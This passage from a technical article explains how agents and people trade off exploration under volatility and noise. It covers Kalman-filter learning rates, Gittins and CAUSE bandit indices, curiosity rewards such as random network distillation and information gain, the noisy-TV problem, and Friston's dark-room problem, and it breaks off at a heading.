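The identity also gives the information in each reading about the brightness. The agent's prediction of the reading has a variance of Σ + s, which would fall to s if the agent knew the brightness. The information is the difference between the entropies of two bell curves with these variances, which is ½ log₂((Σ + s)/s) bits.

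| Volatility v | Noise s | Steady variance P | Steady learning rate K | Information per look (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.54 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.72 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising either the volatility v or the noise s from 1 to 9 leaves the agent more uncertain about the lamp. Raising the noise has the larger effect, increasing P to 2.54, but it cuts the information the agent gets from each look by about two-thirds, while raising the volatility more than doubles that information. An agent's uncertainty therefore does not show how much it can learn from its next look. The steady learning rate depends only on the ratio of v to s, so it is 0.62 again when both are 9.

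The last row shows a lamp that never drifts. An agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about the lamp uses a learning rate of about 1 on its first reading, 1/2 on its second and 1/3 on its third, which amounts to averaging all its readings. Each new reading matters less than the one before, and in the long run the agent stops learning.

### Why drift makes exploring worth more and noise makes it worth less

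An agent may learn something from an action and still lose more by taking it than the information is worth. Researchers study this trade-off with bandits, sets of slot-machine arms whose payoffs an agent can discover only by pulling them. The agent can pull only one arm per turn, so trying one means forgoing the others. In 1979, John Gittins showed how to assign a value to a single arm. Suppose the agent can either keep pulling the arm or stop for good and receive a fixed payment every turn. The Gittins index is the smallest payment for which it would stop immediately. The amount by which the index exceeds the arm's expected payoff is the exploration bonus, the value of what the agent might learn by pulling.

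The three lamps can be treated as arms where "on" gives a reward of 1, "off" gives -1, and rewards lose 5% of their value with each turn of delay. The arm that gives 1 or -1 at random has an index of 0, the same as its average reward, so its bonus is 0. The arm that gives either always 1 or always -1 also averages 0, but a single pull shows which it is, and the agent can then keep pulling or stop. Its index is therefore 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90, all of which is bonus. An arm that the agent knows always gives 1 has an index of 1 and no bonus. Only the arm with a positive information gain has a bonus.

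Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, extended the analysis to arms whose hidden payoff drifts with volatility v, like the lamp's brightness, and whose rewards carry noise of variance s, like its meter readings. The index is then the agent's estimate m plus a bonus that depends on P, v, s and how much the agent discounts the future. Piray proved that, for a fixed P, the bonus never rises with noise and never falls with volatility.

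The proof for noise compares two agents whose arms have the same hidden payoff, but one agent sees less noisy rewards. That agent can add random numbers to the rewards it sees and so copy any strategy the other agent could use. Since the added noise averages zero, the copied strategy earns the same expected reward, so the first agent's best strategy is at least as good as the other's. The other agent can't do the reverse, because it can't remove the noise from its own observations.

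The proof for volatility relies on the agent's freedom to retire. Suppose retirement gives a reward of 0 and the next pull will move the agent's estimate to either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The agent will keep pulling at +1 and retire at −1, so it can expect a reward of 0.5 per turn from then on. If the estimate will move to +2 or −2 instead, it can expect 1 per turn. A wider spread of possible estimates is worth more because the agent benefits from the high ones and can avoid the low ones by retiring.

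The variance of this spread is (P + v)²/(P + v + s). With P, v and s all equal to 1, it is 1.33. Raising only v to 4 increases it to 4.17, while raising only s to 9 reduces it to 0.36. Volatility also leaves the agent more uncertain after the pull, so later pulls can still change its mind. Piray works backwards from the last turn to show that these gains add up and never cancel.

Two popular methods don't make this distinction. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods choose the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which in Piray's version is m + 2√(P + v). Thompson sampling draws a random value for each arm from the agent's beliefs about it and picks the arm with the highest draw. In both, noise matters only through its effect on P, so two arms with the same estimate, variance and volatility are treated the same even if one is far noisier.

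The Gittins index is guaranteed to be optimal only if arms don't change while the agent isn't choosing them. When every arm keeps drifting, the best strategy is generally too hard to compute, so Piray derived an approximate formula, CAUSE, by working out what the agent would estimate an arm's hidden payoff to be if it knew the arm's future rewards would turn out well. Noise weakens the link between the hidden payoff and those rewards, which shrinks the bonus. With P and v equal to 1, the formula gives a bonus of 0.45 when s is 1 and 0.38 when s is 9. The UCB bonus is 2.83 in both cases.

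The theorem holds P fixed, but noise also keeps an agent uncertain, which raises the bonus. If the agent pulls both arms until P settles at the values in the table above, the order reverses, and CAUSE gives the clean arm a bonus of 0.37 and the noisy one 0.65. The UCB bonuses are further apart, at 2.54 and 3.76. The theorem therefore means that, of two equally uncertain arms, the noisier one is less worth exploring, but a good agent doesn't always explore noisy arms less.

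### What the simulations found

Piray compared these strategies on four drifting arms over 200 turns, averaging 1,000 runs. The score was regret, the discounted reward an agent lost compared with one that could see the hidden payoffs, so lower is better. In the mixed setting, volatility was 1 or 4 and noise was 9 or 25. In the second setting, all arms had the same volatility, but noise was 9 for two and 900 for the others. In the third, all arms had the same noise, but volatility was 1 for two and 100 for the others. The Whittle index in the table extends the Gittins index to arms that keep changing when the agent doesn't choose them.

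| Strategy | Mixed | Arms differ in noise | Arms differ in volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the best estimate | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.7 | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| UCB | 47.4 | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| Gittins index | 42.6 | 74.1 | 125.0 |
| Whittle index | 39.3 | 74.7 | 107.1 |
| CAUSE | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

An agent that never explored did far worse than the rest when the arms differed in volatility, but it beat both Thompson sampling and UCB when the arms differed in noise. Those two wasted turns on arms whose rewards gave them little information.

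Part of UCB's disadvantage came from the size of its bonus. When Piray halved it, UCB did about as well as CAUSE in the mixed and volatile settings. But when the arms differed in noise, UCB did worse than CAUSE at every bonus size Piray tried. CAUSE's lead over the Gittins and Whittle indices also largely disappeared with eight or more arms. With two arms, where the best strategy can be computed exactly, CAUSE matched that strategy, while UCB and Thompson sampling trailed it by 10% to 47%.

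All these agents knew the volatility and noise of every arm. An agent that doesn't know them must infer them from its observations, which is hard because both make the observations vary more. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, explain that the two can be told apart because volatility makes successive observations more alike, relative to how much they vary overall, while noise makes them less alike.

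For the drifting lamp, the change from one reading to the next has a variance of v + 2s, because the meter's errors in both readings contribute. A variance of 3 can come from a lamp with a volatility of 3 and a perfect meter, or from a lamp that never drifts and a meter with a noise of 1.5. With the perfect meter, a rise doesn't help predict the next change. With the noisy one, a rise probably means that the meter read too high, so a fall tends to follow, and successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. An agent therefore needs a run of surprising readings, not just one, to tell drift from meter noise.

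An agent that cannot attribute variation to noise will attribute it to change in the world, and vice versa. Piray and Daw simulated both kinds of learner. The one that could not detect noise raised its learning rate when noise increased, though it should have lowered it. The one that could not detect volatility learned more slowly when the world changed faster.

Piray gave agents the same defects in the bandit task. An agent blind to noise explored the noisiest arms 2.6 times as often as a healthy agent, an increase of 3.5 percentage points. An agent blind to volatility explored too little where the payoffs changed fastest. These errors shifted the agents' exploration without reversing its direction, because uncertainty grew enough in noisy arms to outweigh the mistaken inference. When Piray held that uncertainty fixed, the effect on the bonus reversed, as it had for the learning rate.

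### How people adjust their learning

The Kalman filter predicts that people should learn faster in a volatile world and more slowly in a noisy one. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues tested the first prediction in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007). Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, and the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants met the volatile phase first.

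The researchers fitted a learning rate to each person's choices in the later part of each phase and found that it was higher in the volatile phase. An ideal Bayesian learner given the same trials showed a similar change, and it predicted people's choices better than models with learning rates fitted to each person. Another 18 people did the task in a brain scanner. Their anterior cingulate cortex, which helps monitor the results of actions, was more active after an outcome when estimated volatility was higher. The change in learning rate was only a trend in this group, which completed far fewer trials.

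Volatility can raise learning rates considerably. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, they averaged 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility.

The rectangle task could not test the second prediction because its outcomes had only two possibilities. Piray and Daw point out that the variance of such an outcome depends entirely on its probability, so an experimenter cannot adjust the noise separately. They proposed experiments that vary volatility and noise independently. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) reports one, run online with 2,532 people. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movement created the volatility, and wind that blew the bags off course created the noise. Volatility and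 noise were each high or low in four separate blocks, and participants did not know the values.

People's learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise, as Piray and Daw had predicted. The effect of noise was more reliable, with a t statistic of −22.1 against 10.7 for volatility. Some people did not follow this pattern. Fang and Piray classed 349 people as blind to noise and 315 as blind to volatility, using strict criteria that left more than half the sample unclassified. The noise-blind group scored slightly higher on questionnaires about anxiety and depression, and the volatility-blind group scored slightly higher on questionnaires about gambling and similar behaviour. Across the whole sample, however, sensitivity to noise was unrelated to either score.

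In other experiments, noise had the opposite effect. Pulcu and Browning report in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* that people adjust well to volatility but systematically mistake noise for it. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, learning rates after better-than-expected outcomes rose with noise as well as with volatility, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

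The kind of change that people expect may explain the conflict. The Kalman filter assumes slow, steady drift, under which an agent should use roughly the same learning rate for large and moderate prediction errors. But the world sometimes jumps. When it can, a large error is a sign that the old estimate is obsolete, and the agent should learn a lot from it.

An online game included both kinds of change. Players rotated a paddle around a ring to catch beams from a star. For 30 players, the star's average direction jumped to a new value on about one trial in 16. For another 30, it drifted on every trial, with a standard deviation of 15°. In both versions, the standard deviation of the beams' scatter occasionally switched between 10° and 30°. In the drifting version, a Kalman filter given the current scatter would settle at a learning rate of 0.75 when the scatter was 10° and 0.39 when it was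 30°.

Players facing jumps learned much more from large errors than from small ones, while players facing drift learned more evenly from both. All 30 players in the jumping version behaved more like an ideal learner expecting jumps than one expecting drift, but only three of the 30 in the drifting version did. For errors of the same size, both groups learned less when the beams were more scattered.

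But scatter also produces more large errors, and a player who expects jumps learns a lot from each of them. The ideal learner for the jumping version therefore had a higher average learning rate when noise was high, even though it handled noise correctly. The players knew from the instructions whether to expect jumps or drift, and Fang and Piray likewise told their participants that the bird moved and the wind blew. Pulcu and Browning did not explain the structure of their task. Their participants may have expected jumps, which would have raised their learning rates in noisy conditions whether or not they mistook noise for volatility.

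All these experiments measured how people learn from outcomes. A separate prediction is that people also explore volatile options more than noisy ones when they are equally uncertain about both. Piray believes nobody has tested this yet.

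## How does surprise lead an agent to explore, and when does it mislead?

Many tasks give an agent no reward until it has nearly solved them. A maze that pays only at its exit gives no hint about which way to turn, and an agent that moves at random may never get there. Engineers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as

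r = r(task) + β × r(intrinsic),

where β sets how much the agent's curiosity counts. The learning algorithm treats both parts alike and makes actions that led to a high total more likely. If the intrinsic reward is surprise, the agent returns to places it predicts badly. Its predictions there improve, the surprise shrinks, and other places become more rewarding. This cycle turns surprise into exploration, and it works only if the surprise does shrink.

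### Prediction error as a reward

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed in 1991 that an agent should reward itself for its own mistakes. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write his reward as

r = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖,

the distance between the two.

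If the states are camera images or video frames, most of the prediction error may come from details that don't matter. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues published a curiosity module that addresses this. One network predicts which action the agent took between two successive frames. To do this well, it must pick out the features of the scene that the agent's actions affect, and it can ignore the rest. A second network predicts those features for the next frame, and its squared error is the reward. If we model the next features as a bell curve of fixed width around the prediction, this squared error equals the surprise, apart from constants.

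Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested how well agents do with this reward alone. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games, without giving them the score or telling them when a game had ended. Agents that used Pathak's features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used the features of a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once found 11 levels. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, its rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator.

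The researchers think curiosity so often led to higher scores because of how people design games. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys leaves a more complicated pattern, while losing brings back the opening layout, which the agent already predicts well. The agent therefore avoids losing without being told to. In some games, such as Atlantis, a curious agent did worse than one that acted at random.

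Curiosity also helped agents find a rare task reward. In a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room, agents that learned from the task reward alone never found it. With curiosity added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy television

A random world keeps surprising an agent even if the agent's model of it is perfect. Over 100 looks, a lamp that is on at random half the time yields 100 bits of surprise, while a lamp that is always on or always off yields 1 bit. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore watch the random lamp. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment about a curious agent in front of a screen full of static.

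Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. Pathak's features, which leave out what the agent cannot affect, did not prevent the slowdown because the agent's own action changed the picture.

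The problem can also arise without a television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent with a prediction-error reward ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so its error stayed high.

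*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared three knowledge-seeking agents, which have no task reward, in a simulated grid with a source of noise. The Shannon agent's reward is the surprise of each observation. The Square agent's reward is minus the probability it gave to the observation, so it also prefers unlikely ones. The Kullback–Leibler agent's reward is its information gain, the change in its beliefs about the grid. The Shannon and Square agents got stuck on the noise and did not explore, while the Kullback–Leibler agent explored normally.

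In a world without randomness, surprise and information gain are equal on average, because learning can remove all of the surprise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents both eventually behave optimally, by their own measures, in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. Surprise is therefore a good guide in a fixed maze but becomes misleading as randomness is added.

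### Counting visits and random network distillation

An agent can explore without predicting the future by rewarding itself for reaching places it has rarely visited. A common choice is r = 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a place, so the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

Counting fails when the agent sees images, since it may never see exactly the same image twice. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which comes from a model of how likely each image is. Let p be the probability the model gives an image before training on it, and p′ the probability afterwards. If these were true frequencies, p = n/N and p′ = (n + 1)/(N + 1) for an image seen n times among N, and solving for n gives

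n = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p).

If seeing a state raises the model's probability for it from 0.01 to 0.0198, the state's pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.505, the pseudo-count is about 50. Bellemare's agent explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with a best score of 6,600.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced, is simpler:

1. Create a target network with random weights, and never change it.
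2. Pass each new observation through the target network and through a second network, the predictor.
3. Use the squared difference between their outputs as the reward.
4. Train the predictor to make this difference smaller.

The predictor matches the target only on observations similar to those it has trained on, so its error roughly indicates how often the agent has seen similar observations. Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction may fail: the model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may have stopped short of the best fit. Only a lack of examples is a reason to explore. RND removes randomness and lack of capacity as causes, because the target's output is a fixed function of the current observation and the predictor can represent it.

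The researchers compared RND with an ordinary agent that had no bonus and with an agent that had to predict random features of the next frame. The two curious agents were otherwise identical.

| Game | No bonus | Next-frame prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
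| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In 2018, random network distillation (RND) became the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's hidden state, though it needed nearly two billion frames. One run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. Once the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it kept jumping over skulls and slipping between laser gates, perhaps because dangerous moments were rare in its experience.

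RND did not help with long plans. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the final doors, giving up the immediate reward for using them earlier. It found this strategy only rarely, by luck. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a different weakness, the inconsistency of the RND bonus, by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it.

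Rewarding novelty also protects only partly against noise. If a television has 50 pictures and the agent has switched channels 5,000 times, it has seen each picture about 100 times, and the reward has dropped to about 0.1. But a screen of 1,000 black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different pictures. The agent will never see the same one twice, so a reward based on exact counts would stay at 1.

### Learning progress

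In the same year as his first reward, Schmidhuber also proposed that an agent should reward itself for improving its model. In the one-step form, the reward is the model's error on a transition before training on it, minus its error afterwards. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes this reward as the increase in the log probability the model gives to what happened.

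For example, suppose an agent estimates how often a lamp is on by adding one imaginary "on" and one imaginary "off" to its observations. If the lamp is always on, the estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which gives rewards of 0.415, 0.170 and 0.093 bits. These rewards can never total more than 1 bit. If the lamp is randomly on half the time, the first look also earns 0.415 bits, but the next look after 50 "on"s and 50 "off"s earns only 0.014 bits. The agent rightly has little incentive to keep looking, while an agent that seeks surprise still gets 1 bit per look.

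This depends on the agent learning less from each successive look. Suppose instead that its prediction always moves a tenth of the way towards what it sees. If it predicts 0.5 and the lamp comes on, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, for a reward of 0.05. If the lamp then goes off, the error falls from 0.55 to 0.495, for a reward of 0.055. The reward is always one-tenth of the prediction error, so the agent ranks every lamp as a surprise-seeker would. The error falls because the agent tests the model on the same outcome it has just moved towards, even though the model has learned nothing general.

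Bhaskara and Wang make the related criticism that the error after one training step is a noisy estimate of the error that will remain after training, and becomes accurate only once the model has almost finished learning. In-context learners adapt to examples in their input without changing their weights. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* shows that their prediction errors cannot in general supply this reward, because it requires the model's error on transitions it has already seen.

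Hou and colleagues repaired the estimate with a second network, which learns how large an error the previous version of the world model would make on average in each situation. The reward is this expected old error minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. On pure noise, the two are equal on average, so the reward averages about zero. They prove that, under their assumptions, the reward is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The agent therefore earns no reward for learning nothing, but a larger reward does not necessarily mean a larger gain.

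The experiment compared Learning Progress Monitoring with other methods in a simulation of a car on a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and showed the agent random observations. The table gives the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
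| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Pathak's curiosity method went from among the best to the worst when noise was added. Learning Progress Monitoring's performance fell the least, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was small compared with the variation between its own runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points). In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, it explored the most in both noisy versions, while another method did best without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, it earned meaningful scores within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

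Bhaskara and Wang start by rewarding the agent for the model's improvement on every transition seen so far. Each training step changes the error on all of these transitions, and rechecking them would be too slow. If the agent does not discount future rewards, however, the improvements on a transition add up to its current error minus its error at the end of training, and this difference becomes its reward. A transition whose error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over training contributes 0.4, no matter how the error moved in between.

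Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. If a lamp is on at random half the time, the best prediction is 0.5 and the error never falls below 0.5, so an agent that predicts 0.5 gets no reward. If the lamp is always on, the final error is 0, so the same prediction gets a reward of 0.5. Schmidhuber's original reward is the special case in which the agent assumes that every final error is zero.

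The critic learns from the world model's error just after each update, so it overestimates the final error while the model is still poor. Bhaskara and Wang found that its estimates settled well before the model did. Their agent learned faster and built a more accurate model than agents with rewards based on prediction error, visit counts or RND. They tested the agent only in a small grid world and did not compare it with disagreement among several models.

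### Information gain

An agent can also calculate how much it expects to learn before it acts, instead of measuring its progress afterwards. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, call this quantity predicted information gain:

PIG = Σ P(x) × KL(prediction after seeing x ‖ current prediction).

To calculate predicted information gain (PIG), the agent imagines each possible outcome of an action, works out how that outcome would change its prediction, and averages the changes, weighting each by how likely it thinks the outcome is. For a lamp that is always on or always off, PIG is 1 bit, the same as the information gain. If the agent knows only that the lamp has some fixed probability of being on, PIG is 0.08 bits, less than the 0.279 bits it expects to learn about that probability, because PIG counts only the improvement in its prediction of the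 next look.

Little and Sommer tested PIG in three classes of simulated world: mazes of 36 rooms, worlds with completely random connections, and a smaller version of the worlds with one, two or three possible targets per action. In the mazes, an agent that took the action with the highest PIG learned no faster than one that acted at random. The information was often several rooms away, and the agent didn't plan a route to it. An agent that used its model to plan ten steps ahead learned much faster.

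The planning agent also learned faster than agents using earlier methods in the two structured classes of world. An agent that sought rarely visited rooms beat a random agent in the mazes but fell far short of the planner, and it did worse than random in the other two classes. Another agent, which was rewarded for the information it had just gained and learned from experience which actions tended to bring that reward, also generally did worse than random. One likely reason is that an agent can gain the same information only once, so past rewards lead it back to places with little left to learn.

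The researchers then interrupted the agents and tested how well they could use their models to reach a chosen room or find rewards in random places. Only the planning agent was always among the best. But its calculations require a reasonable starting belief about what kind of world it is in, and the amount of computation can grow with the square of the number of states.

VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), which Rein Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, applies information gain to neural networks. It keeps a probability distribution over the world model's weights instead of a single value for each. After each transition it updates the distribution, and the KL divergence between the new and old distributions is the reward. A random outcome that the model already expects to be random barely changes the distribution, so it produces almost no reward. According to Hou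 and colleagues, methods of this type need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images, such as those in Atari games. Rewarding disagreement among several models instead takes less computation, but the agent still has to train every model.

### An alarm that may never ring

Even an exact reward can lead an agent to choose badly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) set aside the difficulty of learning and asked what an agent would do if it maximised each reward perfectly. In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play leaves the display on, and the display responds to buttons with digits and random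 colours by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

Inspection is the better way to explore, because it teaches the agent the rule, and the agent can then imitate the display for itself. Playing can't supply the answer that inspection would have given, since no finite silence shows that the alarm will never ring. Yet an agent that maximises surprise always plays, however much it values the future, because the random colour gives it 1 bit each time the display changes and a dark display gives it nothing. An agent that maximises a count-based reward also plays if it looks ahead 64 steps or more. So does an agent that seeks empowerment, meaning influence over what it will observe, because its buttons still work.

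Information gain does better, but not always. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the alarm will ring or never ring, and that each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before. Of its 2 bits of uncertainty, inspection removes 1 at once and listening removes the other later. An agent that plays instead of inspecting also learns both bits eventually, as the alarm rings or the silence lengthens. Both agents gain the same total information over an endless run, so an agent that maximises the undiscounted total has no reason to inspect. An agent that has a deadline or discounts the future will inspect because it learns sooner.

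How the agent measures a change in belief also matters. Viteri and colleagues consider choices between complete information at once and less information in stages. Take an agent that thinks a lamp is equally likely to be always on or always off, and let its reward be the sum of the absolute changes in its two probabilities. One clear look moves its beliefs from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0, which gives a reward of 1. Suppose instead it sees only vague hints, each of which moves its beliefs by 0.25 in one direction or the other until it is certain. After three hints its average reward is 1.25, higher than for the clear look, even though it has gained only 0.59 bits on average instead of 1. Information gain avoids this problem because its expected gains add up to the total fall in uncertainty. If the number of possible worlds is finite, Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total of information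 gain always favours the better explorer.

### Different worlds suit different rewards

These examples are small and chosen to make a point. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards in randomly generated networks of 100 states. Most of the networks contained rooms joined by corridors. Some had a "sink" room that was easy to enter by accident, some had a "source" room with exits to many places, and some had a room where actions led to a random neighbouring state. The agents built a model of their world and used it to plan. The researchers scored them on how many states they discovered, how accurate their models became and how evenly they visited the states.

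Information gain was generally the best reward for discovering states and building an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. Surprise did nearly as well as information gain early on, but once surprise-seeking agents had learned enough, they spent much of their time in the random room. When the researchers calculated every reward at each step for a single agent moving at random, the correlation between surprise and information gain was at least 0.87. The two rewards are similar for most of an agent's experience and differ only in places that stay random after the agent has learned them.

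Information gain has the opposite weakness. Once the agent knows its world, the reward falls to zero everywhere and the agent wanders at random, with no particular reason to check whether anything has changed. A novelty reward keeps the agent moving around, but how well it works depends on the shape of the world. Novelty-seeking agents were among the best at discovering states arranged in a long corridor and among the worst when the corridor branched into a tree, because they sometimes preferred a new state to an untried action and missed whole branches.

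Across 135 classes of world, an agent that gave equal weight to novelty and information gain was close to the best on all three measures. It was also good at finding rewards that the researchers had hidden. All the agents had perfect memory and explored small worlds, so the mixture may not work as well for a neural network that learns from images.

### Do random outcomes attract people?

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested people with a kind of noisy television. Participants moved through a network of images by clicking on one of three discs under each image. They knew that three goal images existed, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and they had to reach a goal five times. A disc under one image on the main route led to a set of 50 others. In that set, two of the three discs under each image led to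 another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the main route. The researchers made the chance of reaching a second goal about one in 100 million, so each person could in practice find only one.

The analysis covers 57 people. During the first search, they learned to avoid dead ends and spent more time in the random part in the second half than in the first. Those who had found the 2-franc goal kept searching the random part, with no sign of giving up over the four remaining rounds. Even some of those who had found the 4-franc goal, and so had nothing better to look for, continued to visit it. Confusion does not seem to explain this, because more than half the participants could later draw the whole route to the goal from memory.

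Of the models of novelty-, surprise- and information-seeking agents fitted to people's choices, the novelty-seeking model fitted best. It predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. An agent that sought information gain would have lost interest in the random part.

For the group that had found the 2-franc goal, looking further made sense, since two better goals existed and the random part was an obvious place to search for them. The stronger evidence that randomness itself attracts people comes from the 4-franc group, but the effect there was weaker and only some people showed it. The models had about 30 parameters, and the researchers describe them as summaries of behaviour, not as proof of what drives it. They also point out that clicking through random images is more like scrolling through social media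 than watching static.

Which reward best describes people's exploration may depend on their goals. *Novelty is not surprise* reports an earlier experiment without random outcomes, in which novelty also explained people's search for a goal better than surprise did. The researchers suggest, however, that people who had to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* gave participants no goal, minimal instructions and no external reward. Both expected learning progress and novelty contributed to what they chose to explore.

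## Would an agent that avoids surprise explore at all?

Surprise, novelty and information gain all reward an agent for going where its predictions are poor. By contrast, Karl Friston's free energy principle, an influential theory in neuroscience, holds that living things keep their surprise low over the long run, and that perception, learning and action all serve this end. An agent that works this way seems to have good reason to avoid experiences it could learn from.

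### Why living things would minimise surprise

The argument in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) begins with the fact that an animal can survive in only a few of the states it could be in. The human body works best at around 37 °C, so a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C is rare and signals danger. Let P(o) be the probability of each observation o for an animal of a given kind living its normal life. The surprise of an observation, −log P(o), is low for normal readings and high for dangerous ones. An animal that keeps its average surprise low will stay mostly in the states where its kind can live.

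The animal usually cannot calculate this surprise, because it would have to add up every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. Friston's proposal is that it reduces its free energy instead:

F = KL(Q ‖ P(causes | o)) − log P(o).

Q is the animal's current belief about the hidden causes, and P(causes | o) is the belief Bayes' rule would give. The KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never below surprise. Adding the two terms gives the average of log Q − log P(causes, o) over Q, which the animal can calculate from its belief and its model alone.

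Suppose a mouse's model gives a 10% chance that a hawk is overhead, and an 80% chance of a passing shadow if there is a hawk and 10% if there isn't. The overall chance of a shadow is then 17%, so seeing one carries 2.56 bits of surprise. If the mouse leaves its belief in the hawk at 10%, its free energy is 3.02 bits. If it raises that belief to 47%, as Bayes' rule requires, its free energy falls to 2.56 bits. No change of belief can lower it further, but the mouse can avoid future shadows by running for cover.

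### The dark room

An agent could keep its surprise low by finding a room where nothing happens and staying there. Few animals do this, a mismatch that critics of Friston's free energy principle call the dark-room problem. In *Free energy minimization and the dark room problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark answer that animals have built-in expectations, which a dark room violates.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the same answer by distinguishing two averages. H[S] is the entropy of the states an agent visits, and H[S | m] is its long-run surprise given its model m, which includes inherited expectations such as not being dehydrated. Suppose an agent can stay in the dark or go outside, where it sees one of eight equally likely scenes. The entropy of its observations is 0 bits in the dark and 3 bits outside. But if its model gives darkness a probability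 of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among the eight scenes, each observation carries 6.64 bits of surprise in the dark and only 3.01 bits outside. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a bat might have different expectations.

This reply assumes that the agent doesn't revise its expectations to match its recent experience. Suppose the agent starts with a model equivalent to 100 earlier looks, one of them dark, and adds each new look to the count. After 1,000 looks in the dark room, it gives darkness a probability of 1,001/1,100. Another dark look then carries only 0.14 bits of surprise, which makes the dark room the least surprising place it knows.

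A built-in aversion to dark rooms also doesn't explain why an agent would seek out anything new after leaving one. The paper that distinguishes the two averages treats that as a separate question.

### Sun and Firestone's challenge

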